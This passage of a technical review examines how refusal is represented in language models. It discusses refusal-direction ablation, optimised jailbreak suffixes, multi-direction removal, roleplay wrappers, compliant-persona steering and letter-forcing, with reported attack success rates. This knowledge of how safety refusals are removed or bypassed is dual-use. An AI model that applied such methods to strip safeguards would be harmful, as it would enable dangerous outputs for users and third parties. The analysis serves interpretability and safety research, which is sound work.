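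In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether instructions can cause refusal without the refusal direction. They computed refusal directions for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from harmful and harmless prompts, ablated those directions, and added different instructions to the requests. Removing one direction still stopped the models from refusing harmful queries when the instruction was to decline them, but it had little effect when the instruction was to refuse every request whatever its topic.

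These models can evidently refuse on command without using the safety direction. But a safety instruction, which is closer to what Llama 2's system prompt contains, gave them no additional protection. Llama 2's resistance may therefore be specific to how Meta trained that family to follow system prompts. It also protects only against people who can't change the system prompt.

### A suffix that weakens the same direction

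Arditi and colleagues studied one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B to find out whether a prompt attack affects the same direction. They generated 100 suffixes of 20 tokens each and chose one that worked on a wide range of requests.

In one experiment, researchers ran 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused, each alone, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, they measured how closely the residual stream aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes, but with the optimised suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

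They then traced the change to attention, which each layer computes with several separate heads. The team picked the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend mainly to the request, but with the optimised suffix present, they attended to the suffix instead and added much less to the refusal direction.

This is what we would expect if refusal had a single control. Ablation deletes the signal after it has formed, while the suffix keeps most of it from forming, so using both should achieve little more than ablation alone. But the evidence covers only one suffix on one small model. It shows that the signal weakened when the attack worked, but not that this caused the model to comply. A stronger test would be to add the direction back while the suffix is present and see whether refusal returns.

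### One direction is not yet one switch

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but it could still be only one stage in a chain. The cable to a burglar alarm's siren meets both conditions, since cutting it silences the siren and sending a current down it sets the siren off, but another part of the alarm detects the burglar.

The direction could similarly represent something that leads to refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is unclear and that it might stand for "harm" or "danger". Gemma's refusal to discuss yoga fits this reading, because the model gave danger as its reason. In the base versions of four of the models, harmful prompts also aligned with the direction much more than harmless ones did. This fits the earlier evidence that pretraining teaches a model to recognize harm.

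The prompts that researchers use to find a direction also affect what it controls. Removing a direction that Joad and colleagues computed from safety refusals left many other kinds of refusal in place. When they computed one from a mixture of all 11 of their categories, removing it suppressed refusal broadly across categories in all three models they tested. A single direction can thus affect refusals made for different reasons, which is good evidence for a shared control. But that direction may not be unique, since Wang and colleagues found that different methods produced distinct directions with similar effects.

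Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing one direction doesn't show whether the information it carries is necessary, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the model. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as the vector (y, y). Removing the first entry gives (0, y). If later layers read only the first entry, the behaviour that depends on y fails, even though the second still holds y.

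Jiang studied small sequence models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, and removed the direction that a simple classifier used to read the answer. A new classifier trained on the altered activations was as accurate as the original in every case tested.

These experiments didn't involve refusal, but the argument limits what the refusal results can establish. A model may still represent harm after ablation. However, ablation cut Llama-3 8B's refusal rate from 95% to 1%. This is strong evidence that no other copy of the signal could trigger refusal by itself in that model, at least for the requests and prompt format tested.

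The result doesn't show whether the control is sharp or gradual. It also may not extend to reasoning models, because none of the 13 models writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Where ablation has to act

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from every layer and token, so their main result doesn't show where in the model refusal is determined, or whether that happens in a single place. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the same method to a different behaviour and explains why the removal covers every layer. If researchers remove a direction at only one layer, later layers can write it back.

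Experiments on fewer layers suggest that the middle of the model matters most. Wang and colleagues stopped safety refusals in both of their models by ablating only the middle third of the layers. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports much weaker effects from a narrower band. Removing one direction in that band left a Llama model refusing 85% of harmful requests, down from 97%, and a Qwen model refusing 92%, although one direction was enough in a Gemma model. The paper uses a different method to find its directions, so the narrower band may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

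In Gemma-2-9B, the effect of removing a refusal direction depends on the layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing a direction for harm-related refusals had almost no effect at layer 9 but worked at layer 20. At layer 31, removing it also changed the wording of the responses, from first-person refusals to impersonal warnings that a request or a chemical is dangerous.

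Ablating the direction only at the last layer seems to be too late. *Centered Ablation* (2026) finds that this removed the opening refusal in the same model, but 116 of 240 responses still deflected the request in some other way, and the ASR stayed near 14%. All the earlier layers can still use the direction, so the model can avoid helping even when it doesn't begin with "I cannot".

An informal 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B computed a separate difference-in-means vector for each layer. Removing these layer-specific vectors produced an attack success rate of 97% on 100 requests, measured by phrase matching. Layer 12 was the most effective single layer, and removing its vector everywhere also gave 97%. Skipping layer 12 altogether gave 98%.

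So ablation doesn't have to act at layer 12, but this isn't strong evidence that the layers contain independent copies of the signal. The residual stream carries forward whatever layer 12 adds, so ablation at layer 13 can remove most of it. A better test for independent copies would be to leave long stretches of the model unablated and check whether refusal recovers.

### Smaller and newer models

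In at least one small model, removing a single direction was not enough to eliminate refusal. *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, another informal study, scored compliance from 0 to 1 on 100 harmful prompts. Removing the best single direction brought the average to only 0.21, and removing directions from several layers together brought it to about 0.36. Comparable edits to Qwen 1.8B usually produced compliance above 80%, and in Llama-3.1-8B removing one direction was again largely sufficient.

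After the edit, the Llama-3.2-1B model sometimes answered requests about theft but often still refused those about murder or explosives. The study proposes that a second tier of refusal blocks the most serious requests. But a single refusal signal that varies in strength could produce the same pattern. If the edit removed only part of that signal, the model would be most likely to keep refusing the requests that produce the strongest signal.

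The choice of prompts may also have made the direction less effective. The study paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites other work in which this kind of pairing failed to yield a working refusal direction. The pairing can't be the whole explanation, because the same approach worked in the study on Qwen 1.8B.

Newer open models don't consistently resist direction removal better than older ones. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases, and the newer model's refusal rate after removal ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher.

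## How many directions carry refusal

Averaging over harmful and harmless prompts gives only one vector for each layer and token position, so it can find a direction that controls refusal but can't show whether other directions in the same model do too. Researchers who looked for more have found several in every model they searched. These aren't necessarily separate controls, though, because many directions can affect a single quantity.

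### Searching by gradient descent

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Wollschläger and colleagues, replaces the averaging with a search. The search starts from a random vector and uses gradient descent to adjust it in small steps until it has two properties. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that adding more of the vector to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the vector makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse but leaves its behaviour on harmless requests unchanged.

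The team ran the search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Removing the new directions worked about as well as removing the difference-in-means ones. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench was 80.3% with the new direction removed and 79.7% with the old one removed. Removing the new directions also caused a smaller drop in TruthfulQA scores, by about 40% on average. The difference-in-means direction is therefore neither the only one that works nor the most precise.

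Wollschläger and colleagues searched for additional refusal directions using target answers and refusals that they had generated by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction. Every new direction therefore had to reproduce the effects of the original one. The team acknowledges that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Concept cones

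The team then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for a set of vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

has both properties. These combinations form a concept cone. In two dimensions it is the wedge between two arrows, and in three it looks like the corner of a room. The weights can't be negative because subtracting one of the vectors might work against refusal.

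To test each cone, the team drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in the smaller models. Qwen2.5 14B supported larger cones than Qwen2.5 1.5B, perhaps because its residual stream has 5,120 entries instead of 1,536. Causing refusal was easier than stopping it. In the Qwen2.5 models, adding almost any direction from even the largest cones still made the model refuse.

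A single control can produce a cone, so a cone alone doesn't show that a model has several controls. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, a later layer adds them, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 8. A harmful request at (5, 5) has a total of 10, so the model refuses. Removing either entry leaves a total of 5, and the model complies. A harmless request at (2, 1) has a total of 3, and adding 6 to either entry raises it to 9, so the model refuses. Directions between the two entries also work. Ablating (0.6, 0.8) moves the harmful request to (0.8, −0.6), a total of 0.2. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, although the model's refusal depends on only one total and one threshold.

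The directions in a real cone aren't interchangeable. The team sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and, for each request, kept whichever worked best. For comparison, they removed a single direction and generated the same number of responses by random sampling. With only a few tries, using several directions succeeded more often, which suggests that the direction that must be removed to stop refusal differs between requests. But this could also happen in the two-entry example. For a request at (9, 2), removing the first entry leaves 2 and stops refusal, while removing the second leaves 9 and doesn't.

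### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

Vectors at right angles, or orthogonal vectors, have a dot product of zero. If v has length 1 and r · v = 0, removing v from an activation x leaves its component along r unchanged:

r · (x − (x · v) v) = r · x

This guarantee holds only where the removal happens. The next layer computes its output from the altered vector, so it may write back less of r than it otherwise would.

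Wollschläger and colleagues used their search to find a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ran 128 harmful requests through the model. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction, with and without ablating the other. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Ablating either of two orthogonal directions may therefore stop refusal partly because it also suppresses the other.

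To exclude such cases, the team introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x be the activations at some layer in a normal run, and let x′ be the activations at the same layer when the researchers ablate direction μ. A second direction λ is unaffected if

cos(x, λ) = cos(x′, λ)

at every layer. The two directions are representationally independent if this also holds with λ and μ swapped.

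The team changed their search to penalize directions that broke this condition. They looked for a direction independent of the difference-in-means direction, then for another independent of both, and so on. They found several, and removing any one of them stopped refusal much more often than removing a random vector did. The later directions were weaker, either because the search gets harder with each added condition or because the model contains only a few such directions.

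Representational independence concerns how strongly each direction is present, not how later layers use it. In the two-entry example, removing one entry doesn't change the other's value, even though both contribute to the same total.

### Removing independent directions together

The most informative test removed several independent directions from Gemma 2 2B together. The attack success rate rose steadily and passed the difference-in-means baseline at four directions, after which the gains became smaller. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did no better than removing one, so the improvement doesn't come simply from deleting more of the residual stream.

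The steady rise in ASR is evidence against full backups, which would have kept it low until the team removed the last one. The team didn't remove the difference-in-means direction, and removing any one of the others should have barely weakened it, so a full backup in that direction would have kept the model refusing. However, the search enforced independence only between pairs of directions, so removing four together may have weakened the difference-in-means direction even if no single removal did.

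Dependent stages and partial contributions are harder to tell apart. Removing the first independent direction alone gave an ASR of about 36%. Suppose several directions each had this effect on a model that answers 2.5% of harmful requests when unedited, as Gemma 2 2B does. If the directions are partial contributions whose effects add on the log-odds scale, removing two would raise the ASR to 92%. If they are dependent stages, and each removal has an independent 36% chance of breaking a stage that refusal needs, the ASR would be 59% after two removals, 74% after three and 83% after four.

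The baseline for Gemma 2 2B was 78.6%, so the dependent-stage calculation also exceeds it at four directions. But the later directions were weaker than the first, which would slow the rise under either assumption. The averages therefore don't show which assumption is right.

The team also checked whether a prompt can affect one of these directions, since a direction found by optimisation might never matter in ordinary use. They searched for adversarial suffixes that would both produce compliance and suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes weakened it and succeeded 36% of the time. A prompt can therefore affect the direction, but this search deliberately targeted it, so the result doesn't show that ordinary attacks work this way.

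### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusal instead of the search method. The cosine similarities between their 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B range from −0.06 to 0.92. They describe the similarities as typically 0.4 to 0.6, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range. The directions for crime and hate speech are nearly the same, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests are almost orthogonal. The directions form two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

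Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so these differences are not sampling noise. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain them either, since every category covered many topics. In one test, the team rewrote safety prompts to request things the model couldn't do, while keeping the topic the same. Steering with a direction computed from the new prompts raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Five other kinds of rewriting had much smaller effects or none.

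The team tested steering along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the main strength they report for Gemma, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, except for the direction from incomplete requests, which left refusal of harmful prompts at 50% in Qwen.

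When a model refuses almost everything, real differences between directions are hard to see. Results at lower strengths are more useful:

| Direction added to Gemma-2-9B | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |

At the same strength, the two directions have different effects, but doubling the strength of the weaker one gives almost the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. We would expect this if both directions change the same quantity, one more efficiently than the other. If that quantity is measured along a direction w, and a steering direction has cosine similarity c with w, adding the steering direction at strength α changes the quantity by αc. A direction with half the similarity therefore needs twice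 the strength to produce the same change.

However, the starting point of these curves is uncertain. The team chose harmless prompts so that the model would refuse 50% of them without steering, but the model refused only 20% to 29% at the lowest steering strength tested.

The choice of direction more clearly affected the reason the model gave for refusing. The team checked 25 harmful requests per direction. When they steered Gemma along the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, all 25 refusals cited the model's own limitations. When they used the direction from inappropriate topics, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The effect was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason for both directions.

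### Removing the same directions

The directions differed much more under ablation. Joad and colleagues pooled refused requests from all 11 categories, removed one direction at a time, and counted how many of the requests the model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
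| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Even mixture of all 11 categories, average of five runs | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Best method for each model | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The paper's main table labels the last row as the even mixture, but the detailed results in the appendix show that the label is wrong. The Qwen figure comes from a curated sample of a single safety dataset. The Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five runs of a method that selected short questions the model had clearly refused. The even mixture did much worse.

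This weakens the earlier evidence that a direction mixed from all 11 categories suppresses refusal broadly. One direction can still stop most refusals in each model, but mixing the categories doesn't reliably find it. The Llama figures may also be too high, because that test used requests that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may not have refused all of them even without the intervention.

A second inconsistency is between the main text and the table. According to the text, removing "the safety-derived direction" almost eliminated safety refusals, and in Gemma it left none for crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics. But the general safety direction in the table stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, so these can't be the same direction. The most likely candidate is the direction from the curated sample, which stopped 95.7% of Gemma's refusals in the safety group and 25.0% in the other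 group. Those results broadly match the text, but the paper doesn't confirm that this is the direction described there.

The general safety direction and the curated one come from the same dataset and averaging method, and differ mainly in the sample of prompts. Removing the first stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals overall, while removing the second stopped 75.8%. So when removing a direction fails to stop refusal, the cause may be a poor estimate of the direction that controls refusal rather than a separate control elsewhere.

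A poor estimate can also explain why a direction works well for steering but badly for ablation. Suppose again that the control lies along w, and that the estimated direction has cosine similarity c with w. Ablating the estimate leaves 1 − c² of the signal. If c is 0.5, 75% of the signal remains, and even if c is 0.9, 19% does. Stronger steering can compensate for a low c, but ablation can remove only what lies along the chosen direction. A single control could therefore produce both sets of results, although this doesn't prove that it does.

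Some refusals do seem to depend on something else. The best direction for Gemma stopped 97% of refusals in the safety group but only 41% in the other group. Part of this gap may come from scoring, because the automated judge sometimes counted a sensible follow-up question as a refusal, such as when the model asked what kind of food a friend likes before suggesting a restaurant. Many requests in the other group are incomplete, so asking for more information would often be the right response.

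### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions have similar effects. They examined Llama-3.1-8B and three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384 features at each layer. For each category in Gemma, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At layer 20, any two categories shared at least 767 of their top 1,000 features.

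Other features were more specialised. Some responded mainly to requests to transcribe audio, for example, and others to requests for threatening messages. The team concludes that refusal has a shared core of features and a long tail of others for particular subjects and styles. Each refusal direction would then be a different mixture of the two. This could explain how the directions differ in geometry but still act on the same control.

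They also steered the models with the average direction of the ten highest-ranked features in each category. In Gemma, refusal of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, as it had with the original directions. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

The overlap figure probably overstates how much the categories share. A list of 1,000 features can include many that have little to do with refusal, and most categories used the same harmless prompts, which makes their lists more alike. The feature labels are also uncertain, since a language model described the same feature as responding to harmful public messages in one analysis and to requests for unsupported media in another.

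The features in the shared core are also only known to be active together, which doesn't show that refusal depends on them. To test whether the core controls refusal, researchers could disable only the core and then only the specialised features. The analysis covers a single token position, just before the answer begins, so it may miss differences between categories earlier in the model's processing.

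### Removing many directions at once

Newer methods remove several directions together, which often suppresses refusal better than removing one. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) divided the activations on harmful prompts into 16 regions and computed a direction for each. They then searched for the most effective combinations of two to seven directions, and these beat the single direction in all eight models tested.

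| Model | One direction | Two directions | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.6% | 88.1% |

Part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. Wollschläger and colleagues reported an ASR of about 80% in Llama 3 8B and 79% in Gemma 2 9B after removing one difference-in-means direction. Their prompts and judge differed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap from the baseline's 15.1% and 38.9%. In Qwen 7B, where the single direction already worked well, the gain was only 7 percentage points. The search also had an advantage because it could choose among many combinations based on how well they worked on a separate set of harmful requests.

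The directions in these combinations were similar to one another and to the single direction, though not identical. Piras and colleagues interpret them as different facets of refusal, but they could also be imperfect estimates of the same control. Suppose that each estimate has a cosine similarity of c with the true direction and that their errors are unrelated. Completely removing k of them leaves this share of the signal:

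(1 − c²) / (1 + (k − 1)c²)

If c is 0.8, removing one estimate leaves 36% of the signal, removing two leaves 22%, and removing seven leaves 7%. The attack would keep improving, with diminishing returns, even though the model has only one control.

Llama 2 was tested with its default system prompt, under which removing one direction had left most of its refusals intact. That earlier result suggested either a second barrier or a poorly located control. The rise from 0% to 59.1% shows that much of this resistance depends on activations close to the original direction. This fits a poorly located control somewhat better, although a second barrier could also rely on nearby directions.

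In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) studied Qwen 3 reasoning models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 20% with one direction removed, 62% with three, and 73% with five. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it was only 19% with five removed. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in either model, so general disruption doesn't explain the higher success rates.

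The first direction mattered most. Removing only the others was much less effective. When Winninger added each direction to harmless prompts in the 8-billion-parameter model, only the first clearly caused refusal. The second did so on some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, and the rest had almost no effect. The later directions therefore don't have both of the properties that Wollschläger and colleagues required. They look more like smaller contributors to refusal, or leftovers from an imperfect estimate of the first, than like separate switches.

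Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because removing one direction was enough to stop most refusals in the older Qwen 72B. The Qwen 3 models also write out their reasoning, which may support refusal in a way the older models lacked.

Another way to count dimensions is to measure how many are needed to describe the activations. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the data. Activations on wrongly refused harmless prompts needed more components to reach 80% of the variance than activations on refused harmful prompts. But this measures how varied the activations are, and much of that variation may have nothing to do with refusal. The activations for a refused chemistry question and a refused law question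 would differ in many dimensions even if both refusals depended on a single direction.

### From directions to controls

We can't infer the number of controls from the number of directions. As the two-entry example shows, a single total can produce a whole cone of refusal directions. Conversely, several backups that all act through one direction can look like a single control when researchers remove that direction. Comparing attacks that remove one direction with attacks that remove many doesn't solve this problem because, as Young points out, the methods also differ in what they optimise and how widely they search. A more successful attack therefore doesn't show which theory of refusal is right.

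Researchers learn more from removing directions together than from counting how many they can find. The gradual rise in Gemma 2 2B is hard to reconcile with full backups, and the Qwen 3 8B results suggest one main direction with weaker contributors. Both results fit the single-scale account, in which several directions contribute to one quantity. But they are averages over many requests, so they could also arise if different requests depend on different mechanisms.

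A better experiment would remove the directions one at a time, in different orders, and record the log-odds of refusal for each request after each step. If the directions contribute to one total, removing a given direction should lower the log-odds by about the same amount whatever the order. The log-odds would fall suddenly at the last removal if the directions are full backups for one another, or at the first if they are stages that depend on one another.

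## From recognising harm to declining: the stages of refusal

Refusal could involve several steps even in a model that stops refusing when one direction is removed. The model might first detect that a request is harmful, then select refusal as the response, and finally generate the refusal text. These steps would be dependent stages if each relied on the one before. Researchers can look for this sequence by finding cases where a later step fails while an earlier one still works.

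### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often without the chat template tokens that normally follow a request. The model has already read the whole request before it reaches those tokens, so something important for refusal must happen there.

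They compared the residual stream at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At each position, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

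The clusters are inconclusive because the model might have misjudged these requests by the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a causal test on Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, yet adding it to harmless requests also made the models refuse. To distinguish the two directions, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no.

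| Request | Steering | Usual answer | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The first row is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harm, since a direction that only triggered refusals would not produce "Certainly". The second row is weak evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement, because "No" was already the answer. The last row suggests that the refusal direction pushes the model towards negative words, even when those words are wrong. Zhao and colleagues said in an online discussion that, without the fixed answer words, the model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something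 like "No".

The harm signal also survives some attacks. When Zhao and colleagues used it to classify prompts that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, it identified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. An exploratory study, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, adds evidence that part of this signal predates refusal training. It found that directions from late pretraining checkpoints could steer the finished chat model modestly, while those from post-training worked much better.

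These results show that a harm signal can cause refusal, and that refusal can fail while the signal remains. But Wang and colleagues found that models can refuse on command without the signal, so refusal doesn't always need it.

### Attacks on either stage

If recognition and refusal are dependent stages, an attack should work by suppressing either signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that successful attacks weaken the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction before the model writes its first token, and that different classes of attack fall in different regions of the plane the two directions define. For example, the optimised suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied weakened the refusal direction.

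Ifebi and colleagues found that models given translated requests sometimes fail to recognise harm and sometimes recognise it but still don't refuse. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, training simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in late layers, so the models seem not to recognise harm in these languages. For languages with more training text, such as Turkish and Hindi, the classifiers scored at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models still often failed to refuse in these languages, which Ifebi and colleagues attribute to activations that don't extend far enough along the refusal direction.

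The evidence that recognition of harm survives is weaker here than in the work by Zhao and colleagues. Each harmful request differed from its harmless partner only in a short phrase, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the phrase. The study also measured activations after the template tokens, where the harm and refusal signals are harder to separate.

### Harm or sentence style?

An informal study of nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, argues that the refusal direction mostly tracks wording. Its author derived a direction from 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". The test used 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a command and a statement about something harmful, such as bombs, and a command and a statement about something harmless, such as candles.

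Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected its position along the direction much more than whether it was harmful. The effect sizes were 0.638 and 0.083, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much variation a factor explains after accounting for the others. In 77% of the comparisons, the harmless sentence scored higher than the harmful one.

This finding doesn't apply to the direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. They derived it from two sets of prompts that both consist mostly of instructions, so much of the difference between commands and statements cancels out. The phrase-based direction comes from comparing two styles of reply, so it includes style. The informal study also didn't test whether removing or adding its direction changed refusal. Its result was the same in base models that hardly refuse, which suggests that it measured something other than learned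 refusal.

The author tried to answer the first objection by computing another direction from harmful and harmless commands alone, and style still dominated. But the author used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average before looking for variation. The average difference between the paired commands is the effect of harm that all the pairs share, so the analysis may have removed the very effect it was meant to find.

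A milder version of the objection has better support. Zhao and colleagues' last test suggests that the refusal direction affects word choice as well as the decision to decline. Their separate harmfulness direction is the better candidate for a representation of danger.

### Roleplay breaks the link

Roleplay attacks wrap a request in a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested four of these wrappers on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. With a wrapper, they refused at most 10.4% on average.

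The team paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then measured the average difference between their activations. If this contrast is r without the wrapper and δ with it, the share that survives along the original direction is

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

For example, if r is (3, 4) and δ is (1, 0.5), then ρ is 5/25, or 0.2.

When roleplay ended refusal, ρ in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the model kept refusing despite the roleplay, ρ at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Recognition of harm therefore largely survives roleplay, but the signal that should carry it into the answer weakens.

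The system prompt might explain some of this, because the Llama and Qwen models received it only with the plain requests. But Gemma, whose template has no system prompt, had similar figures of 0.80 for the request and 0.11 for the start of the answer.

To test whether the faded signal matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast back at the start of the answer. At the best settings, this restored refusal for every request that roleplay had unlocked. Removing the contrast from plain harmful requests stopped refusal in up to 96.8% of cases. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team built and tested the edits on the same requests.

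They were more careful when they studied the parts of a wrapper separately. On new requests, they shifted the activations to undo the average effect of the scenario text, which cut harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The same shift raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The shift therefore pushes the model towards refusal in general and doesn't restore its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

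In Llama, three attention heads in layer 15 carried much of the scenario's effect. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 points. Inserting their outputs from the scenario prompt into a prompt without it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. Restoring these heads' normal outputs thus often prevents compliance, but disrupting them usually does not cause it, so other parts of the model must help maintain refusal.

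### A compliant persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) argue that an attack can also block refusal after the model has computed it. They derived a "compliant persona" direction from contrasting system prompts and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On 313 harmful requests, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. They then tried to restore refusal.

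| Further change to Llama, with the persona added at layer 20 | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Add refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Add refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts on a late stage, where the model expresses refusal. The pattern across layers is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Removing the persona at layer 18 can't have any effect, because the persona enters only at layer 20, and removing it at layer 20 deletes it as soon as it enters. The recovery at layer 22 is more informative, since the persona had by then passed through two more layers, but it mainly shows that the persona's effect ends when the persona is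 removed.

The early refusal direction may have failed for a different reason. Llama Guard 3 rated 98.1% of the resulting responses as unsafe, but another judge, which scored useful harmful detail from 0 to 3, gave them an average of 0.01. The model was probably producing broken text, so the failure is weak evidence about where refusal takes place.

It is also unclear how distinct this persona is from refusal. Half of the system prompts behind it told the model to withhold information or deflect questions. Zhong and Li point out that the persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 in Llama, far from the −1 of exact opposites. But they added the persona direction at three times a reference length, which also subtracted 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 of that length along the refusal direction. Part of the effect could therefore be ordinary steering away from refusal.

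The experiment shows that a change late in the model can stop refusal even when the earlier layers have run normally, which is consistent with dependent stages. It didn't measure whether the harm signal survived. Most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. Under the persona, 42.2% of Llama's responses counted as harmful, and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful.

### Asking for one letter

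Models that refuse a dangerous question will often answer it as a multiple-choice item. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both in their original multiple-choice form and without the answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its ten open-ended attempts.

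On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, it still gave a probability of about 0.5 to the word that begins its refusals when only the answer options were added. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced this to about 0.05, so the options weren't the main cause of the drop in refusal. Such an instruction also rules out the opening words, where much of a model's refusal is concentrated.

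The team used the tuned lens to estimate, at each layer, which token the model would output. In open-ended questions, Llama's refusal word became gradually more likely from about layer 11. In multiple-choice questions it never did, and the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18. At layer 11, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that Llama usually refused. For the multiple-choice versions of those questions it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts.

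Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing an answer letter competes with refusal and takes effect first. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. This small recovery didn't occur in Qwen.

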